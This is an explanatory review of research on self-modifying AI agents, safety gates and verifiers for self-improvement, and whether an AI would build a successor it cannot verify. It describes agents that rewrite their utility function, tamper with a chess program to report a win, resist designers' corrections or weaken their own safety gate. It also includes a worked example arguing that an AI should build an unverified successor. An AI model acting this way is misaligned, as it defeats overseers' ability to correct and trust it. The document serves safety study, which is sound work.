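Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when the option to self-modify is harmless. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that makes these choices based on everything that has happened so far. A utility function *u* scores each step from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to maximize

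$$u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \ldots$$

The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a point of utility ten steps away counts for about a third of a point now.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
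|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future | Gives itself a utility function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, so it may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command and has no further reason to play well. An ignorant agent sees no difference, because it expects to keep playing as before. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad according to its present utility function, so it leaves the function alone.

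Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also make the best choices, according to its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. If the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that an agent built to win at chess will tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win.

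The proof assumes that the agent perfectly predicts what each modification will do to it and always finds the best option. Such an agent has little reason to modify itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves that an agent with enough computing resources to evaluate all its options will never self-modify if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

### Small errors of choice that grow

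Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent make small mistakes. They call an agent an *ε*-optimizer if the expected discounted utility of its choice is never more than *ε* below that of the best choice:

$$Q(\text{chosen}) \ge Q(\text{best}) - \varepsilon$$

An agent that can't modify itself stays within *ε* of the best at every step. If it can modify itself, the expected future utility it has lost by step *t* can be as large as

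$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most utility that any agent could collect from that point on. If *γ* is 0.9, it equals 10. With an *ε* of 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 67 | 10 |

Suppose the agent could install a new planner that works perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing afterwards. From step 67 on, the planner loses all 10 points, but at step 1 the agent discounts that loss to 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or about 0.0096. This is less than 0.01, so an *ε*-optimizer may install the planner.

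A single bad choice can cause this loss, without many small mistakes. The loss grows because the damage was far away and seemed small when the agent made the choice. Tětek and colleagues point out that this is no problem for someone who really cares that little about the distant future. It matters if the designers care about the distant future and added the discount only to make the agent's calculations manageable. Weaker discounting slows the growth, and with *γ* at 0.99 the possible loss takes about 920 steps to become total.

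Losses from imperfect knowledge start out larger but don't grow, because the agent won't adopt a policy that looks worse according to its nearly correct knowledge. An agent that chooses perfectly but whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step can lose up to 0.2 points out of 10. If its predictions of the environment are off by 1 percentage point, it can lose up to about 1.65.

In this model, the agent's "knowledge" covers only the utility function, the environment and the discount factor. Wrongly predicting the effect of an edit to its own code would therefore count as a mistake of choice, which is the kind of error that can grow.

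These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly. Their agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody outside it can correct it. But their result shows that keeping each error small does not guarantee good behaviour later.

### A gate for an endless series of changes

A separate safety gate could check the agent's changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep approving good changes forever while limiting the total risk. The system proposes a series of changes to its weights. Let *δ*<sub>*n*</sub> be the chance that the gate approves change number *n* if it is unsafe, and let TPR<sub>*n*</sub> (the true positive rate) be the chance that it approves the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

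$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The expected number of wrong approvals stays limited only if the gate's error rates, added up over all changes, have a finite sum. A constant error rate of 1% fails this requirement because each change adds 0.01 to the sum. A rate of 1%/*n* on the *n*th change also fails, since 1% + 0.5% + 0.33% + … eventually passes any limit. A rate of 1%/*n*² meets it because the total never exceeds 1.65%.

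A finite sum can still allow a lot of risk. A sum of 1 meets the requirement, but if it were spread evenly over 100 changes and every proposal were unsafe, the chance of harm would be the same 63% as before.

Requiring the true positive rates to have an infinite sum rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects nearly everything. If the sum were finite, the gate would approve only a limited number of safe changes, and the system would eventually stop improving.

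Scrivens proves that some gates can't meet both requirements. The theorem covers a gate that classifies each change by a small set of measured features, under these assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes each come from a fixed probability distribution.
- Any range of feature values that contains safe changes also contains unsafe ones.
- The features don't separate the two groups too sharply. (The exact condition is a limit on a quantity called the Rényi divergence.)
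- The error rate falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*<sup>*p*</sup>, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.

The true positive rates then have a finite sum. The reason is that the gate can reduce its wrong approvals only by also rejecting more safe changes. Suppose the gate has a single feature, whose values follow two bell curves of the same width, and the average for safe changes is one standard deviation higher. The best possible gate then does this well:

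| Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes approved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

For these curves, Scrivens's general bound becomes

$$\text{TPR}_n \le 2.72\, \delta_n^{2/3}$$

If *δ*<sub>*n*</sub> is 0.01/*n*², the right-hand side is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>4/3</sup>, and its sum over all *n* is about 0.45. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would on average approve fewer than one in total.

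The problem is less severe when the number of changes is limited. With a total error allowance of 1, the best gate could approve about 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000, or 87 of a million.

### How a sound verifier escapes

A verifier is sound if it approves a change only when it has a proof that the change is safe. Its *δ*<sub>*n*</sub> is always zero, as it is for a proof-based system whose axioms are true, so the sum of the *δ*<sub>*n*</sub> is finite. The only remaining requirement is that the verifier keeps approving a steady share of safe changes.

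Scrivens gives a simple example for a controller that steers a machine past obstacles. Suppose the present controller always stays at least 2 metres away from them, and changing its weights by a distance of 1 can never move the machine's path by more than 4 metres. Any change smaller than 0.5 is then safe, because it moves the path by less than 2 metres. In general, the verifier accepts changes smaller than

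$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

where *m* is the safety margin and *L* is the greatest effect that a change of size 1 can have. The check takes almost no time, but somebody first has to prove that *m* and *L* are correct for every situation the guarantee covers.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing 147,456 added weights. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 test changes inside the permitted distance passed, but that is also consistent with a failure rate of several percent. Scrivens estimated *L* from 100 random changes and multiplied the result by five, so this version of the verifier had no mathematical proof. The preprint does report proven limits for systems with up to 17,408 weights.

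### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem applies most directly to changes in weights. Scrivens excludes discrete changes, such as edits to program text, where safe and unsafe changes may not overlap in the way the theorem requires. Most of the self-modifying agents in earlier examples edit text rather than weights, so the theorem doesn't directly limit their gates.

Overlap depends on what the gate measures. Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification, but the verifier in the example uses just one feature, the size of the change. A classifier could measure the same feature and reject anything larger than *r*. Since no change smaller than *r* is unsafe, the overlap assumption fails for this feature and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof therefore limits gates with ambiguous features, and a classifier can avoid this limit if it measures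 a feature that reliably identifies some of the safe changes.

A gate that reliably separates safe changes from unsafe ones may be difficult to find. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the average scores for safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. When the difference is 0.09 standard deviations, a gate that approves 1% of unsafe changes can approve only about 1.3% of safe ones, which is hardly better than approving changes at random.

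A gate can also collect more evidence for each change. When every test gives an independent, noisy measurement, averaging more tests separates safe from unsafe changes more clearly. If the measurements follow a bell curve and the gate must still approve half of the safe changes, cutting the rate at which it approves unsafe changes from 1% to one in a million takes about four times as many tests. A gate that tests each new change slightly more than the last could satisfy both of Scrivens's requirements without proving anything, but only for harm that shows up in the tests.

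Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility result can fail if the error rate falls more slowly than any allowed power but still has a finite sum, as 1/(*n* ln² *n*) does. The number of approved changes would then grow without limit, but very slowly.

Every change the verifier approves lies within the same small distance of the original weights, a limit that the two sums don't show. The verifier can approve an unlimited number of variations on the original system, but the system can't move beyond that distance until somebody verifies a new starting point. According to Scrivens's formula for language models, the permitted distance for a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B allows only about two ordinary training steps. The preprint counts approvals, and a system could receive infinitely many without improving much.

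### Better scores that make later learning harder

A gate might also approve a change that raises the agent's score now but weakens its ability to learn later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

One example is an agent that learns to sort points on a line into two classes. For each point *x*, it calculates a polynomial, such as 2*x*² − *x* − 1, and assigns the class according to whether the result is positive or negative. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree (the highest power of *x*) whenever that improves its score on the data it has.

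Each increase in the polynomial's degree looks reasonable, because a higher-degree polynomial can fit the data at least as well. But a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten data points, even random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence that the agent will classify the next point correctly.

The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Polynomials up to degree 9, for example, have a VC dimension of 10. Wang and colleagues combine all the classifiers the agent could come to use through its own edits into one family. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension.

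The guarantee can fail even if every edit raises the score. Wang and colleagues prove that it will fail for an agent that can always increase its flexibility and whose utility function directly rewards doing so. Most agents have no such reward, but they could still lose the guarantee unless a designer limits how flexible they can become.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks can memorize random labels, yet they often learn well from real data. A program with limited memory always has a finite VC dimension, though it may be so large that the guarantee would require more data than anyone has. In practice, the useful question is how fast an agent's flexibility grows compared with its data.

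*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety. Human feedback and other corrections work only if the agent can still learn from them. An edit could leave the agent's performance unchanged but make it respond less to later corrections, and a test of current behaviour would miss this.

### One error budget for all edits

A simple way to limit the total risk is to set an error budget and divide it among the edits. With a budget of 5% for 100 edits, the gate's chance of a wrong approval can be at most 0.05% on each edit. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then at most 5%, even if the mistakes aren't independent.

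Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate, which uses one budget for all edits without dividing it. Before looking at the validation data (examples set aside for checking), the designer fixes the largest family of classifiers the agent may ever use, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The gate then accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside this family and

$$\text{new validation error} \le \text{old validation error} - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

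Here *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and *ε*<sub>*V*</sub> allows for chance. Apart from a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

where *n*<sub>*V*</sub> is the number of validation examples and *δ*<sub>*V*</sub> is the error budget. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*<sub>*V*</sub>, the measured error of every classifier in the family is within *ε*<sub>*V*</sub> of its true error. If so, every accepted edit is a real improvement of at least *τ*, however many edits the agent tries. The agent can reuse the same examples, because the allowance already covers every classifier it could choose after seeing its earlier scores. This avoids the selection bias that Hu and Tang measured.

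The allowance is large unless the agent has a lot of data. With a *K* of 10, a budget of 5% and 10,000 validation examples, *ε*<sub>*V*</sub> is about 0.036, so an edit would have to reduce the measured error by more than 7 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits raised its scores by 1.1 points on average. Lowering the required reduction to 1.1 points would take about 430,000 examples with the same *K*, and a coding agent's *K* is probably far larger.

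The rule also limits how many edits the agent can make. If the error starts at 30%, the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%, and each edit must reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 edits. Two-Gate therefore can't meet Scrivens's criterion of unlimited approvals, and neither can any other gate that requires a minimum real gain from each edit on a score with a fixed maximum. This makes the criterion a questionable definition of lasting improvement.

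The guarantee assumes that the training and validation examples are independent and come from the same unchanging distribution as later tasks, and that the agent can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest either keeping the gate fixed or allowing only changes to it that preserve the limit on *K*, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting the gate.

### Whether an AI would want a successor it can't verify

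Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI that understood these risks might decide not to improve itself. A more capable successor with different goals could take the resources the first AI needs, or destroy it to avoid interference. An AI that can't verify its successor's goals therefore has the same reason for caution as people building an AI more capable than themselves.

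The AI could train its successor with the same reward it was trained with, but Salib thinks this wouldn't reliably preserve its goals. Training can produce a goal that only correlates with the reward. In an experiment he cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were always scarce in training. When researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

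An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same reward might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI couldn't simply copy its own goals into the new model, because they are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

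In a shorter version of the argument, Salib considers whether an AI could predict a change in its values and stop just in time. He doubts it could, unless it can already read such values from its weights. The evidence on forecasting supports him. When Chen, Lee and colleagues asked language models how training would change their own behaviour, their forecasts did worse than chance.

Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving themselves, and giving a successor the goals they intend. A system that can recognize the danger before it can control a successor's goals should pause, while one that can control those goals first can improve itself right away. Salib expects recognition to come first and control last, because he thinks control is the hardest of the three. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a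 time at around human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

Uncertainty about the result may not prevent these changes. People instructed the self-modifying agents in the earlier examples to edit themselves, and people can train a successor regardless of what the current model prefers. An AI might also accept the risk. Suppose it has a 20% chance of achieving its goals, while a successor would have a 90% chance of achieving its own goals and a 60% chance of sharing the first AI's goals. Building the successor gives the first AI's goals at least a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of being achieved, so the AI should build it despite the uncertainty.

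A more serious objection is that many improvements don't require new goals. An AI could run more copies of itself, use faster hardware or replace a slow algorithm with a faster one that gives the same results. Salib replies that copies might compete if each values only what it achieves itself, and that large groups often act against their members' aims. He also argues that to get faster hardware, the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities.

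These replies leave out a lot of ordinary engineering. An AI can use a faster kernel or rent more processors without building a factory. It can also check the results of a new factoring module, or prove that a new proof checker is faithful to the old one, as in Milawa. These changes don't affect the part of the system that holds its goals, so the AI doesn't need to verify a successor's goals.

Retraining does change that part, so Salib's argument is stronger there. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI might get around the difficulty by first designing a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. But the AI would still have to ensure that the new design had the right goals, and Salib expects that problem to make it pause.
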